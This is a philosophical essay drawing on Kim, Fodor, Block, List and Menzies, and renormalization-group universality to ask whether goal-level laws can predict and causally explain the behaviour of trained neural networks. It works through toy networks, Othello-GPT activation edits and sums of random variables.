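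This has some merit, since a doctor can have good evidence that painkillers relieve pain and no evidence about a long list of brain states she has never heard of. But Block pointed out that this concerns what people know. Kim needs an objective notion of support, on which evidence for one description is equally evidence for any description that the laws of nature make equivalent, whether or not anyone knows of the equivalence. On that notion, Fodor would have to explain why the choice of term matters.

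Fodor also argued that pain differs from jade because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas a silicon creature might be in pain, even if none actually exists. Block thought this made matters worse for Fodor, because an open-ended list of realizers seems even less projectible than a short one.

The better part of Fodor's reply appeals to fact. He argued that reliable large-scale regularities exist even though their physical mechanisms typically vary. He admitted that he did not know how such complicated small-scale events produce stable patterns. Loewer uses an example from Philip Kitcher to show what a case-by-case account would miss. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Someone could in theory trace the physical causes of every birth and add up the totals, but the pattern would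 still look like a huge coincidence. R. A. Fisher's explanation in terms of natural selection removes that impression.

Loewer nevertheless rejects the view he attributes to Fodor, that the laws of the special sciences are basic facts that do not hold in virtue of physics. If the laws of physics already determine how every particle moves, such extra laws seem redundant. On the more modest position he describes, physics makes the special-science laws true, but people can state and confirm them in the vocabulary of those sciences without knowing how. The modest position is enough for predicting trained networks, since a goal-level law would be just as useful if it followed from facts about weights and training. But it leaves open which higher-level generalizations will hold.

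### Block's reply

Block offered a partial answer. He thought that Kim and Fodor had both exaggerated how varied realizers are. A thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has, and it probably cannot consist entirely of gas. The laws of nature limit how something that does a complicated job can be built, so its realizers resemble one another. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push different systems towards the same solutions. For example, eyes that evolved separately all have to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

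Block therefore expected a higher-level kind to project for some properties and not for others. His best example of a property that projects comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how animals generalize. After someone enjoys an unfamiliar fruit, the probability that they will reach for another fruit falls roughly exponentially as it becomes less similar to the first. Shepard found the same curve in how pigeons respond to colours and how people respond to Morse code signals. He also showed that a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. We can therefore expect to find it in other perceiving creatures, whatever their nervous systems are made of.

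Other properties depend on details of one kind of realizer. Some people who have lost a hand feel touches to the cheek as touches to the missing hand. This happens because the areas of the human brain that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other, and signals from the cheek spread into the area that the hand no longer uses. We have little reason to expect this in a creature with a different brain. Pain, thought and perception are thus kinds to varying degrees, depending on what we want to predict. Even jade projects a little, since two minerals that look alike are more likely than two random minerals to share other visible properties.

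Block's answer is more useful than Fodor's because it gives a reason to expect a law before anyone has tested it. But Block acknowledged that he did not know how tight the natural limits are, so he could not say how much of Kim's picture is wrong.

### Rosenberg on selection

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, also started from natural selection but expected it to make realizers differ. Selection favours variants for their effects on survival and reproduction, so it cannot favour one of two structures whose effects are the same. Random mutation produces many structures, and as these combine into larger units, the number of ways to achieve the same result grows. Whenever there are at least two good solutions and evolution can reach both, we should expect to find both. Rosenberg granted that the solutions might not differ causally, but he thought it overwhelmingly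 probable that they would.

Selection also favours structures that do a job well enough, so their effects are similar but not identical. The job keeps changing too, because in an evolutionary arms race each improvement in one lineage creates a new problem for its competitors, whose solutions create further problems. Generalizations about how organisms perform a function are therefore true only for a time. "All genes are made of DNA" had to become "All genes are made of DNA or RNA" after the discovery of retroviruses. Rosenberg argued that it failed again with prions, which are proteins that pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Since cognition is much more complex than heredity, he expected its realizers to be even more varied.

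These examples count against laws that link a function to a structure, but goal-level laws link a goal to behaviour. "Agents that seek yellow things go to yellow gems", for example, may be true of agents with very different weights. Likewise, the discovery of RNA genes did not refute the generalization that genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently. Kitcher explained this independence by how chromosomes pair and separate, without mentioning what genes are made of. Rosenberg's argument counts against a goal-level law only if the structural differences eventually show up in behaviour, which for trained networks depends on how training works.

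### What training fixes and what it leaves open

When two features occur together, selection and training similarly leave open which one a system is responding to. According to *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Fodor noted that rewarding an animal for choosing a green triangle leaves open whether it is choosing green things or triangles. The maze agent's rewards likewise left open whether it sought yellow things or lines.

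The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent. A program computes the error of the network's outputs on the training inputs, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. When an agent learns from rewards, as in the mazes, the program shifts the weights to increase the reward instead.

A very small network shows what this leaves open. It gives each object a score, and the agent goes to the object with the highest score. The score is

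*y* = *ar* + *bg*

where *r* and *g* are the object's red and green values and *a* and *b* are the network's only weights. Every training object is pure yellow, so *r* = *g* = 1, and the correct score is 1. The error is

*E* = (*a* + *b* − 1)²

and its slope is the same for both weights:

∂*E*/∂*a* = ∂*E*/∂*b* = 2(*a* + *b* − 1)

Each training step therefore changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, and the difference *a* − *b* never changes. Training stops when *a* + *b* = 1. If the seed sets the initial weights to *a*₀ and *b*₀, the final weights are

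*a* = (1 + *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2 and *b* = (1 − *a*₀ + *b*₀)/2

| Seed | Initial *a*, *b* | Final *a*, *b* | Score for yellow | Score for red | Score for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both networks make no errors on the training objects. But when offered a red object and a green one, the network from seed 1 goes to the red object and the network from seed 2 goes to the green one. They differ because they started with different weights, and nothing in training penalized the difference.

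Inside the training distribution, a generalization such as "these networks give yellow objects a score of 1" projects from seed to seed, because training continues until it is true. Kim could accept this and would compare it to the look of jade, which the two minerals share because people use that look to decide what counts as jade. Rosenberg would not object either, since varied structures should share an effect that training selects for. But the generalization is not very informative. Shapiro called laws of this sort, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, "numbingly dull". In the mazes, the generalization would also be true of both candidate goals, yellow and line.

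The authors disagree about what happens outside the training distribution. On Kim's view, "trained on yellow" is a mixed category like jade. If we test fifty networks that rely on red and then meet one that relies on green, we cannot infer from the first fifty how it will treat a red object. Rosenberg explains why we should expect such mixtures. His point about arms races applies from one generation of networks to the next, though not within a single run on fixed training data. When engineers notice that an agent prefers a yellow gem to a red line, they may add red lines to the training mazes, and a generalization about the old agents may not hold for the new ones.

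Fodor would reply that different weights do not by themselves refute a goal-level law. Only false predictions do, and the category might still project. He would be right, and for some predictions it does. Both networks in the table give a dim yellow object, with *r* = *g* = 0.5, a score of 0.5, although neither was trained on one. They agree on yellow of any brightness and disagree on red and green. Block described this graded projectibility, and here the algebra shows how far it extends. The networks agree on every object for which *r* = *g*, because the score then depends only on *a* + *b*, which training fixes.

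Block's constraints have a counterpart too. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the error, such as λ(*a*² + *b*²), where λ is a small positive number. With this penalty the difference *a* − *b* shrinks at every step, and both weights end up at 1/(2 + λ), or just under 0.5, whatever the seed. All the networks then treat red and green alike. So training depends partly on how a network produces its outputs. The error depends only on the outputs themselves, but the penalty depends on the weights, and the path that gradient descent takes depends on the starting weights. It is harder to say whether such pressures make larger networks agree, because a large network may have many solutions with equally small weights.

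### Local goal laws

Kim's local reductions suggest a more modest aim. A local goal law would cover only networks of a stated type *T*:

for networks of type *T*, behaviour = *f*(*G*, *S*)

where *G* is the goal-level variable and *S* the situation, as before. *T* could be an architecture, a starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights from which several training runs begin) or a training recipe, meaning the training data, the algorithm and the method for choosing initial weights.

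Each of these would make the small networks predictable. If the architecture uses a single weight for both colours, then *a* = *b* in every network. If every run starts from the checkpoint 0.9, 0.3, every run ends at 0.8, 0.2. If the recipe sets initial weights within 0.01 of zero, the final weights lie between 0.49 and 0.51, so the scores for red and green are nearly equal.

A recipe that allows more variation may still support a probabilistic law. Sober worried that the probability in a higher-level law would shift whenever the proportions of the realizers changed. The proportions are stable within one recipe, because the recipe determines how often each kind of initial weights comes up. We might then learn that 70% of networks from this recipe prefer red to green, and this would remain true as long as the recipe stayed the same.

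However, a local law has to do more than describe what a recipe typically produces. If we could predict the behaviour from the recipe alone, we wouldn't need to mention the goal. Including a goal-level variable is justified when networks from the same recipe differ in their goals, and one test that reveals a network's goal lets us predict what it will do in many other situations.

How far such a law helps with prediction depends on how many networks one can train. Suppose a researcher trains 20 agents from one recipe with different seeds, and all of them go to the yellow gem. If 14% of agents from this recipe went elsewhere, the chance of finding none of these in a sample of 20 would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so the researcher can be fairly confident that exceptions are rarer than 14%. But if 5% of agents were exceptions, more than a third of such samples would contain none. If the agents are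 small, the researcher can train more. A company that can afford to train a large model only once would have to rely on smaller models and assume that the law also holds across sizes. It could more easily study variants that start from one checkpoint of the large model, but the results would apply only to that checkpoint's descendants.

Researchers must also decide how narrowly to define the type. If every change to the training data or the learning rate (the size of each step) creates a new type, a local law covers only networks that are nearly copies of those already tested. Kim's critics pointed out this narrowing, and his reply that it leaves the metaphysics untouched does not help someone who needs a prediction. Researchers have to know which changes matter. In the small network, the algebra shows that changing the order of the training objects leaves *a* − *b* unchanged, whereas a new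 method for choosing the initial weights may alter it. For a network with millions of weights, researchers would have to change one part of the recipe at a time, train new networks and see whether the old predictions still held.

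## The causal exclusion argument

Suppose a local goal law holds for every network from some training recipe, so that we can predict a network's moves from its goal. The goal might still not cause those moves, just as a barometer reading lets us predict a storm without causing it. Kim's exclusion argument, which is separate from his argument about jade, suggests that the same may be true of every higher-level state. If pain is distinct from the brain state that realizes it, the brain state seems to cause everything we would attribute to pain.

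### Kim's premises

The argument applies to any higher-level state. For the goal of a trained network, it runs as follows:

1. Supervenience: two networks cannot differ in their goals without differing in their microstates. So a network with a goal is always in some microstate that realizes the goal.
2. Physical closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that guarantees the effect in the circumstances.
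3. Distinctness: the goal is not identical to the microstate that realizes it.
4. No systematic overdetermination: apart from rare coincidences, an effect with a sufficient cause has no other, distinct cause at the same time.
5. So the goal does not cause the network's moves.

Suppose the maze agent's goal makes it turn left. The turn is a physical event, so by physical closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the agent's microstate. By distinctness, the goal would be a second cause. A death can have two sufficient causes when two fatal shots from a firing squad hit the victim at the same moment, but it would be absurd if every move of every agent were a coincidence of this type.

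Supervenience also rules out treating the goal and the microstate as links in a causal chain. An event can have several causes if they form a chain, as when a finger pulls a trigger and the trigger fires a gun. Brad Weslake, in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024), points out that an exclusion principle has to make an exception for chains. The exception doesn't apply to a goal that supervenes on the microstate, because the agent has the goal by being in that microstate, and the goal is not an earlier event that leads to it.

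Kim applied the same reasoning to cases where one higher-level state seems to cause another. An agent's goal of opening a door might give it the goal of finding a key. The new goal supervenes on new activations, so the old goal could produce it only by producing those activations, which already have a sufficient cause.

According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim held that there clearly are mental causes, so we should reject premise 3 and with it non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states supervene on physical states but are distinct from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, this argument is the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism.

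### The forward pass never mentions a goal

The forward pass is the layer-by-layer calculation of a network's output from its input. Someone with the maze agent's weights and enough time could do the whole calculation by hand without using the word "yellow".

This makes something like premise 2 unusually easy to check. Nobody can calculate a person's next movement from a list of their neurons, but an engineer can repeat a forward pass and get the same probabilities. Weslake describes closure as the idea that someone with all the lower-level information about you would learn nothing more about your behaviour by hearing about your mental states. This is true of the agent, because if we already have its weights and the picture, hearing that it seeks yellow things does not improve our forecast.

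However, a complete calculation shows only that the activations and weights are enough to determine the move. Ruling out other causes requires premise 4, a claim about causation that arithmetic cannot establish. Most replies to Kim therefore reject premise 3 or premise 4.

The forward pass is a calculation with numbers, so it is also not a physical description. A computer chip carries it out by moving electric charge. If the activations exclude the goal because they are sufficient for the move, we have to ask whether the charges exclude the activations for the same reason.

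### Do causal powers drain away?

In 2003, Block raised the worry that Kim's premises make causal powers drain away to lower and lower levels. A computer can store an activation of 0.8 in different places in its memory, with more or fewer digits, and on chips with different designs. Activations therefore supervene on the states of transistors (the tiny switches in a chip) but are not identical to any one arrangement of them. The transistors are also sufficient for the agent's move, so by Kim's premises the activations cause nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the transistors and the particles that make them up. If physics has no lowest level, the draining never stops and nothing causes anything.

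Kim replied that causal power does not drain to a lower level if the states at the two levels are identical. If an activation on a particular occasion is identical to a certain arrangement of charge, there is only one cause, described in two ways. But the same reply can be made for goals. If the agent's seeking yellow things is identical to its having certain weights, then the goal causes whatever those weights cause.

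The identity reply is easy to make for a single network, but across networks it brings back the problem of jade, because the goal would be a different cause in each. The goal would also have to be identical to something broader than the exact list of weights, such as having weights within a certain range, since it would survive a tiny change in one weight.

The exclusion argument is therefore hard to use to defend the view that activations are real causes and goals are not. If the argument is sound and activations are not identical to physical states, it rules out activations as causes too. If activations count as causes because they are identical to physical states, each network's goal can count as a cause in the same way.

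### Causes of the right size

Stephen Yablo rejected premise 4. He argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. His example was the pigeon that pecks at anything red, which Ross later used to defend general causes. The target's scarlet shade is sufficient for the peck, but its redness is the better candidate for the cause.

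List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned this idea into a test. On their account, the presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if two statements are true:

(i) if *F* were present, *G* would be present;

(ii) if *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

We evaluate each statement by considering the situations most similar to the actual one. They give the example of a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails condition (i), because a dose of 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails condition (ii), because the patient might have taken 200 mg instead and still recovered. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

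A second example, which the philosopher James Woodward had already discussed, is closer to neural networks. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded signals from neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used these signals to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used each neuron's average firing rate, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average. Suppose one particular sequence realizes a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit. If that sequence had not occurred, another one with the same average would probably have taken its place, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The sequence therefore fails condition (ii), while the intention meets both conditions.

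### One network in two corridors

A toy network shows how much this result depends on the details. The network moves along a corridor with a coin at one end and a bare wall at the other. Two of its units, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, determine where it goes, and what it saw earlier puts them into one of four patterns. In a wide corridor, the network computes the score

*s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

and moves towards the coin if *s* is positive and towards the wall if *s* is negative. Researchers test each pattern in a few wide corridors and label it "seek coin" or "seek wall" accordingly. In narrow corridors, however, other units change the calculation to

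*s* = 2*h*₁ − 3

| Pattern | Goal it realizes | *h*₁, *h*₂ | Wide corridor | Narrow corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seek coin | 2, 1 | 3, goes to coin | 1, goes to coin |
| B | Seek coin | 1, 2 | 3, goes to coin | −1, goes to wall |
| C | Seek wall | −2, −1 | −3, goes to wall | −7, goes to wall |
| D | Seek wall | −1, −2 | −3, goes to wall | −5, goes to wall |

Only pattern B has a different effect in the two corridors. Suppose the network is in pattern A, so it goes to the coin in either corridor.

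In a new wide corridor, the goal meets both conditions. If the network has the goal "seek coin", it is in A or B and goes to the coin. If it lacks that goal, it is in C or D and goes to the wall. Pattern A meets condition (i) but not condition (ii). If the network were not in A, the most similar alternative would be B, whose activations differ from A's by 1 on each unit, whereas those of C and D differ by at least 2. In B the network would still go to the coin. So the goal makes the difference, rather than the particular pattern. List and Menzies call this downward exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

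This contradicts Kim's exclusion principle, under which A is the only cause because it is sufficient for the move. List and Menzies therefore considered a revised principle that rules out only a state and its realizer both making a difference to the same effect. The revised principle is true of the wide corridor.

In the narrow corridor, pattern A does make a difference. If the network were not in A, it would be in B and would go to the wall. Whether the goal also makes a difference depends on which situations count as most similar to the actual one. If a switch from A to B is a minor variation that we should consider, condition (i) fails, because a network with the goal "seek coin" might go to the wall. The pattern then excludes the goal, as Kim expected. If we count only situations in which the network is in A, the goal meets both conditions. The goal and the pattern then both make a difference,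 so even the revised principle is false.

| Corridor | Situations that count as most similar | Does the goal make a difference? | Does pattern A make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | A alone, or A and B | Yes | No |
| Narrow | A and B | No | Yes |
| Narrow | A alone | Yes | Yes |

A causal relation is realization-insensitive if the effect would still occur in some of the nearest situations where the higher-level cause has a different realizer. List and Menzies proved in general that a higher-level cause excludes its realizer exactly when its relation to the effect is realization-insensitive, as in the wide corridor. Whether this condition holds varies from system to system, so we cannot establish the exclusion principle just by thinking about the concept of causation. For the toy network, we have to replace A with B and see where the network goes.

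### How much the result supports

The weak point is the notion of similarity. List and Menzies say that the context, including the habits of each science, determines which variations count, and they suggest that researchers in the special sciences typically expect a causal relation to survive a change of realizer. Someone who doubts that goals are causes could object that this expectation comes close to assuming that they are. With a network, researchers can at least look for evidence about which variations matter. If ordinary inputs put the network in B about as often as in A, it would be arbitrary to ignore B. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raised two further objections and developed an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, which led him to question whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-making.

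List and Menzies's test checks only the nearest situations, which may also be too few to support a law. A goal could make a difference in one network because the nearest alternative patterns all have the same effect, while a network from another seed realizes the goal with a distant pattern that has a different effect. *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* uses a more demanding notion, on which a higher-level property "programs for" an effect only if every possible realizer would have led to it. The goal "seek coin" programs for moving to the coin in the toy network's wide corridors. For a goal-level law, we would need something like Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance, that once we know the goal, further detail makes no difference to the behaviour.

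The result also leaves open whether the cause that meets both conditions has to be a goal. In the wide corridor, the fact that *h*₁ + *h*₂ is positive meets them as well as the goal does, and it is a fact about activations. The monkey's average firing rates are likewise facts about neurons. The test counts against causes that are too detailed, but not against every lower-level cause. Kim could keep physical closure by saying that the positive sum is the physical cause of the move, and that in this network the goal is identical to it. To see whether the word "goal" adds anything, we would have to compare networks that realize the same goal in different ways.

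Kim would also object to the test itself. He understood causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and thought this a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. List and Menzies complained that he never explained what production is. If it means only that the cause is sufficient for the effect in many circumstances, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his failure to become pregnant. Kim could fairly reply that he meant more than sufficiency. But his notion does not help someone who wants to keep activations as causes and discard goals. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.3 does not push anything in the way electrons may push one another, so production would place the causes in the hardware, not in the activations. Someone who wants to know what to change in a network to change its behaviour needs a notion of cause that applies to activations, and difference-making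 supplies one.

### Changing the goal while holding its realizer fixed

Much of this debate now relies on Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, which starts from the idea of a controlled experiment. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* from outside would change *Y* while we hold fixed every relevant variable not on the route from *X* to *Y*. For example, to test whether a pill relieves headaches, we should have people drink the same amount of water with and without it, since water may relieve headaches too.

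This seems to give Kim's side a new argument, which Michael Baumgartner put forward in 2009. To test whether a goal causes a move, we would have to change the goal while holding its realizer fixed. Supervenience makes that impossible, so by Woodward's theory the goal causes nothing. Lawrence Shapiro replied that this is the wrong test. If we want to know whether more than 70 mm of rain in a month makes a plant grow, it would be pointless to demand that we change whether the rainfall exceeds 70 mm while keeping the exact amount the same.

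Woodward accordingly amended the theory so that we need not hold fixed the variables on which *X* supervenes. In her chapter of the volume, Vera Hoffmann-Kolss argues that this exempts far too much. In her example, someone always takes a useless headache pill with a large glass of water. The variable "match" is 1 if the person takes both or neither, and 0 otherwise. If we know the value of "match" and whether the person drank the water, we can work out whether they took the pill. Taking the pill therefore technically supervenes on "match" and the water together, so we need not hold the water fixed, and the useless pill appears to cure headaches. She shows that similar tricks work for almost any two variables, and that more complicated tricks get around simple bans on artificial variables.

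Weslake offers a different repair, which requires us to hold fixed only variables that can appear in the same causal model as *X* and *Y*. Variables can appear in the same model only if each can be set independently of the others. A goal and a microstate that guarantees it fail this condition, so we need not hold the microstate fixed. The repair does not help a dualist, who thinks that a mental state could vary while everything physical stayed the same. On that view, the mental state and the physical state can appear in one model, and changing the mental state alone would have no effect if physical closure is true.

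Hoffmann-Kolss grants that this is technically better than the exemption but thinks it has a drawback. A pendulum's length determines how long each swing takes. If that counted as making it impossible to set the two independently, they could not appear in one model, and the length would not be a cause of the swing time. Weslake therefore has to distinguish what the laws of nature make impossible from what is impossible in a stronger sense, and not every philosopher accepts that distinction.

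The distinction is easier to draw in trained networks, at least in practice. A formula determines the second layer's activations from the first layer's, just as a formula determines the pendulum's swing. But an engineer can set the two layers independently by stopping the forward pass, overwriting the second layer with any numbers and letting the calculation continue. By contrast, no engineer can put the toy network in pattern A and give it the goal "seek wall" without changing the weights.

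Weslake also found a weakness in the interventionist theory that his repair does not remove. In a pocket calculator, what a calculation means depends partly on the device's physical state and partly on how people interpret its symbols. If we change the physical state and keep the interpretation fixed, both the meaning and the display change, so the theory counts the meaning as a cause of the display. Yet the calculator would display the same symbols however people interpreted them. Interventionists cannot simply deny that anything with this structure is ever a cause, because air has the same structure and counts as a cause of a match lighting, even though only its oxygen matters. Weslake concludes that interventionists still need to explain why only some factors with this structure are causes.

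This affects how researchers should define a goal. Suppose they use the label "seeks what its designers wanted". Whether the label fits the maze agent depends on the agent's weights and on what the designers wanted. If we hold the designers' wishes fixed and alter the weights, the label and the route may change together, and the interventionist theory would then count seeking what the designers wanted as a cause of the route. But with the same weights, the agent would take the same route even if its designers had wanted something else. This is another reason to use a goal-level variable that depends only on the network itself.

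### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can investigate more directly whether something inside a network is idle by changing it and seeing what happens. In a well-known example from 2022, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists contained no description of the rules or the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) recounts that the model nevertheless learned to give a high probability to legal moves.

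To find out how, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a separate, usually small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Their probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a clever enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training and work out the board by itself. The toy network can illustrate a related possibility. Give it a third unit that is always 1 in patterns A and B and −1 in patterns C and D, but that has an output weight of zero:

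*s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + 0 × *h*₃

A probe could read the network's goal from *h*₃ without a single mistake, yet changing *h*₃ would never change where the network goes.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations from which the probe decoded the state of a square, so that it would decode a different board, and let the model continue. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board. The representation that the probe found was therefore unlike *h*₃ or a barometer, because the model used it to choose moves.

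The edit doesn't answer Kim's argument, since he would say that the new activations caused the new predictions. No edit could answer it, because changing what the activations represent requires changing the activations, just as changing whether the rainfall exceeds 70 mm requires changing the amount of rain. On the difference-making view, the edit is strong evidence that what the model represents makes a difference to its moves, but it covers only half of the test.

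In the toy network, if we replace pattern A with C, which realizes the other goal, the network goes to the wall instead of the coin in both corridors. From this edit alone, we can't tell whether the goal or the particular pattern is responsible, so we also have to replace A with B, which realizes the same goal. This changes nothing in the wide corridor but makes the network turn round in the narrow one. Causal abstraction, which maps a network onto a simpler causal model, builds on the same idea by requiring that edits to the network and the model have matching effects.

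Edits can mislead whether or not they change behaviour. Setting *h*₁ to 100 would send the toy network to the coin, but the network never produces such a value, so this would reveal little about how it normally works. An edit that has no effect does not prove that the edited part does nothing, because other components may compensate. The board that Othello-GPT keeps track of is also not a goal. An edit that reverses one turn in one maze may have changed only that turn. To show that it changed the goal from "yellow" to "line", researchers would have to find that the edited agent also goes to red lines in mazes with other layouts.

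## Universality in physics and why small-scale detail drops out

Fodor admitted that he did not know how complicated and varied small-scale events produce stable large-scale patterns. Without an answer, we cannot tell whether a pattern will hold for an untested realizer. Physicists have an answer for one family of cases. Fluids and magnets have almost nothing in common at the atomic scale, yet they obey the same law near certain temperatures. In the 1970s, physicists worked out why the atomic differences stop mattering there.

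Universality means that systems with different small-scale make-up share large-scale behaviour. Physicists explain it with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages out fine detail and rescales the result to find which details still matter at large scale.

### An exponent that fluids and magnets share

Water in a strong, sealed container separates into liquid and vapour. Heating makes the liquid less dense and the vapour denser, until the two become indistinguishable at water's critical point, about 374°C. Other fluids have quite different critical temperatures, such as 17°C for xenon and −229°C for neon. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids against temperature, with each quantity as a fraction of its value at that fluid's critical point, and found that all eight fell on one curve.

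Close to the critical point, the curve follows a power law:

density of liquid − density of vapour ∝ *t*ᵝ

Here *t* is the fraction by which the temperature is below the critical temperature, and β is a critical exponent. If β is 0.33, moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the difference in density, since 8 to the power 0.33 is about 2.

A magnet loses its magnetization above a certain temperature. According to Rodriguez's *Idealizations and Analogies* (2021), the magnetization of magnets whose atoms point up or down along a single axis follows the same law near that temperature, again with β at about 0.33. So does the degree of order in certain alloys, whose two kinds of atom are regularly arranged until heat scrambles them.

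Other systems have other exponents. If the forces between the particles are short-range, the exponents depend on the number of spatial dimensions, *d*, and the number of components of the order parameter, *n*. The order parameter is a quantity that is zero on the disordered side of the transition and non-zero on the other. A difference in density is a single number, so *n* = 1. An atomic magnet that can point anywhere in space has three components, so *n* = 3. Systems with the same *d* and *n* form a universality class.

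Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, reproduces values of β that Leo Kadanoff gave in 1971, including 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.359 for helium as it turns into a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. Batterman puts helium in the same class as the others, within experimental error. Rodriguez puts it in a different class, and it does have a different order parameter, with *n* = 2. Rough measurements can therefore make two classes look like one.

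An older theory, which replaced the influence of each atom's neighbours with an average, had already predicted that different materials would share exponents. But it predicted a β of 1/2 for all of them, in any number of dimensions, and experiments gave other values. Physicists needed the renormalization group to explain why the exponents depend on dimension and symmetry, and on little else. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) therefore argue in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* that this, rather than the agreement of unlike systems, was the real puzzle.

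### Coarse-grain, rescale, repeat

The Ising model is a grid of arrows that each point up or down. Its energy is

*E* = −*J* × (sum of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over neighbouring pairs) − *h* × (sum of all *s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is +1 for an arrow that points up and −1 for one that points down, *J* is the strength of the interaction that lines up neighbours, and *h* is an outside magnetic field. When the grid is cold, most arrows agree. When it is hot, they point at random. In between they form patches, and the typical size of a patch is the correlation length. As the temperature approaches its critical value, the correlation length grows without limit, and there are patches inside patches at every size. Distant arrows are then correlated although each interacts only with its neighbours, which makes a direct calculation hopeless.

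Kadanoff got round this by changing the description in stages:

1. Coarse-grain: divide the grid into blocks of three by three, and replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its nine arrows do.
2. Rescale: shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Find the values of *J*, *h* and any other interactions that would make the new grid behave, at large scale, as the old one did.
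4. Repeat.

A list of numbers describes each grid: *J*, *h*, the strength of any interaction between second neighbours, and so on. Each round turns one list into another, so repeated rounds trace a path through the space of possible lists. A fixed point is a list that a round leaves unchanged. If two materials start from different lists but their paths lead to the same fixed point, they must behave alike at large scale, because each round preserves large-scale behaviour.

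Nothing happens to the magnet itself along this path. Only the description gets coarser.

Each round also divides the correlation length by three, so at a fixed point it must be zero or infinite. Only a system exactly at its critical temperature, where the correlation length is infinite, reaches the fixed point that governs critical behaviour. A system slightly off that temperature comes close to the fixed point and then moves away.

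### Why sums of coins and sums of dice look alike

Physicists usually have to approximate the third stage for a magnet, but for sums of random numbers the whole procedure is exact and takes a few lines.

Suppose we start with a large set of independent random numbers, such as coin tosses scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails. We add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2. Adding is the coarse-graining, because we can't tell from a sum of 0 which coin came up heads. Dividing by √2 is the rescaling, because the sum of two of these independent numbers is spread √2 times as widely as either one. We then repeat both steps on the new set.

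Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth, roughly, how much more often extreme values occur than in a bell curve. Cumulants obey two rules. When we add independent variables, we add their cumulants, and when we multiply a variable by *c*, we multiply its *k*-th cumulant by *c* to the power *k*. Adding a pair therefore doubles the *k*-th cumulant, and dividing by √2 multiplies it by (1/√2)ᵏ. So each step has the effect

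new *k*-th cumulant = 2^(1 − *k*/2) × old *k*-th cumulant

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (*k* = 1) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance (*k* = 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Third (*k* = 3) | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Fourth (*k* = 4) | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |

Ten steps combine 1,024 of the original numbers into one. To compare a fair coin, a die and a coin that lands heads one time in ten, we first shift and scale their scores so that each has mean 0 and variance 1.

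| Starting distribution | Third cumulant: start → after ten steps | Fourth cumulant: start → after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 → 0 | −2 → −0.002 |
| Die | 0 → 0 | −1.27 → −0.001 |
| Biased coin | 2.67 → 0.08 | 5.11 → 0.005 |

The starting shapes are quite different, but after ten steps hardly any of the difference is left. We expect 512 heads from 1,024 fair coins, with a standard deviation of 16, and a total of 3,584 from 1,024 dice, with a standard deviation of about 55. The chance of exceeding the expected figure by more than one standard deviation is 15 or 16% in both cases.

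The bell curve with mean 0 is the fixed point. Its third and higher cumulants are all zero, and if we add two independent draws from it and divide by √2, the result follows the same curve.

The mean, by contrast, grows with each step. If a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, its mean score is 0.01. After ten steps the mean is 0.32, and after twenty steps, or about a million tosses, it is about 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean for a fair coin. Nobody would notice the same bias in a hundred tosses.

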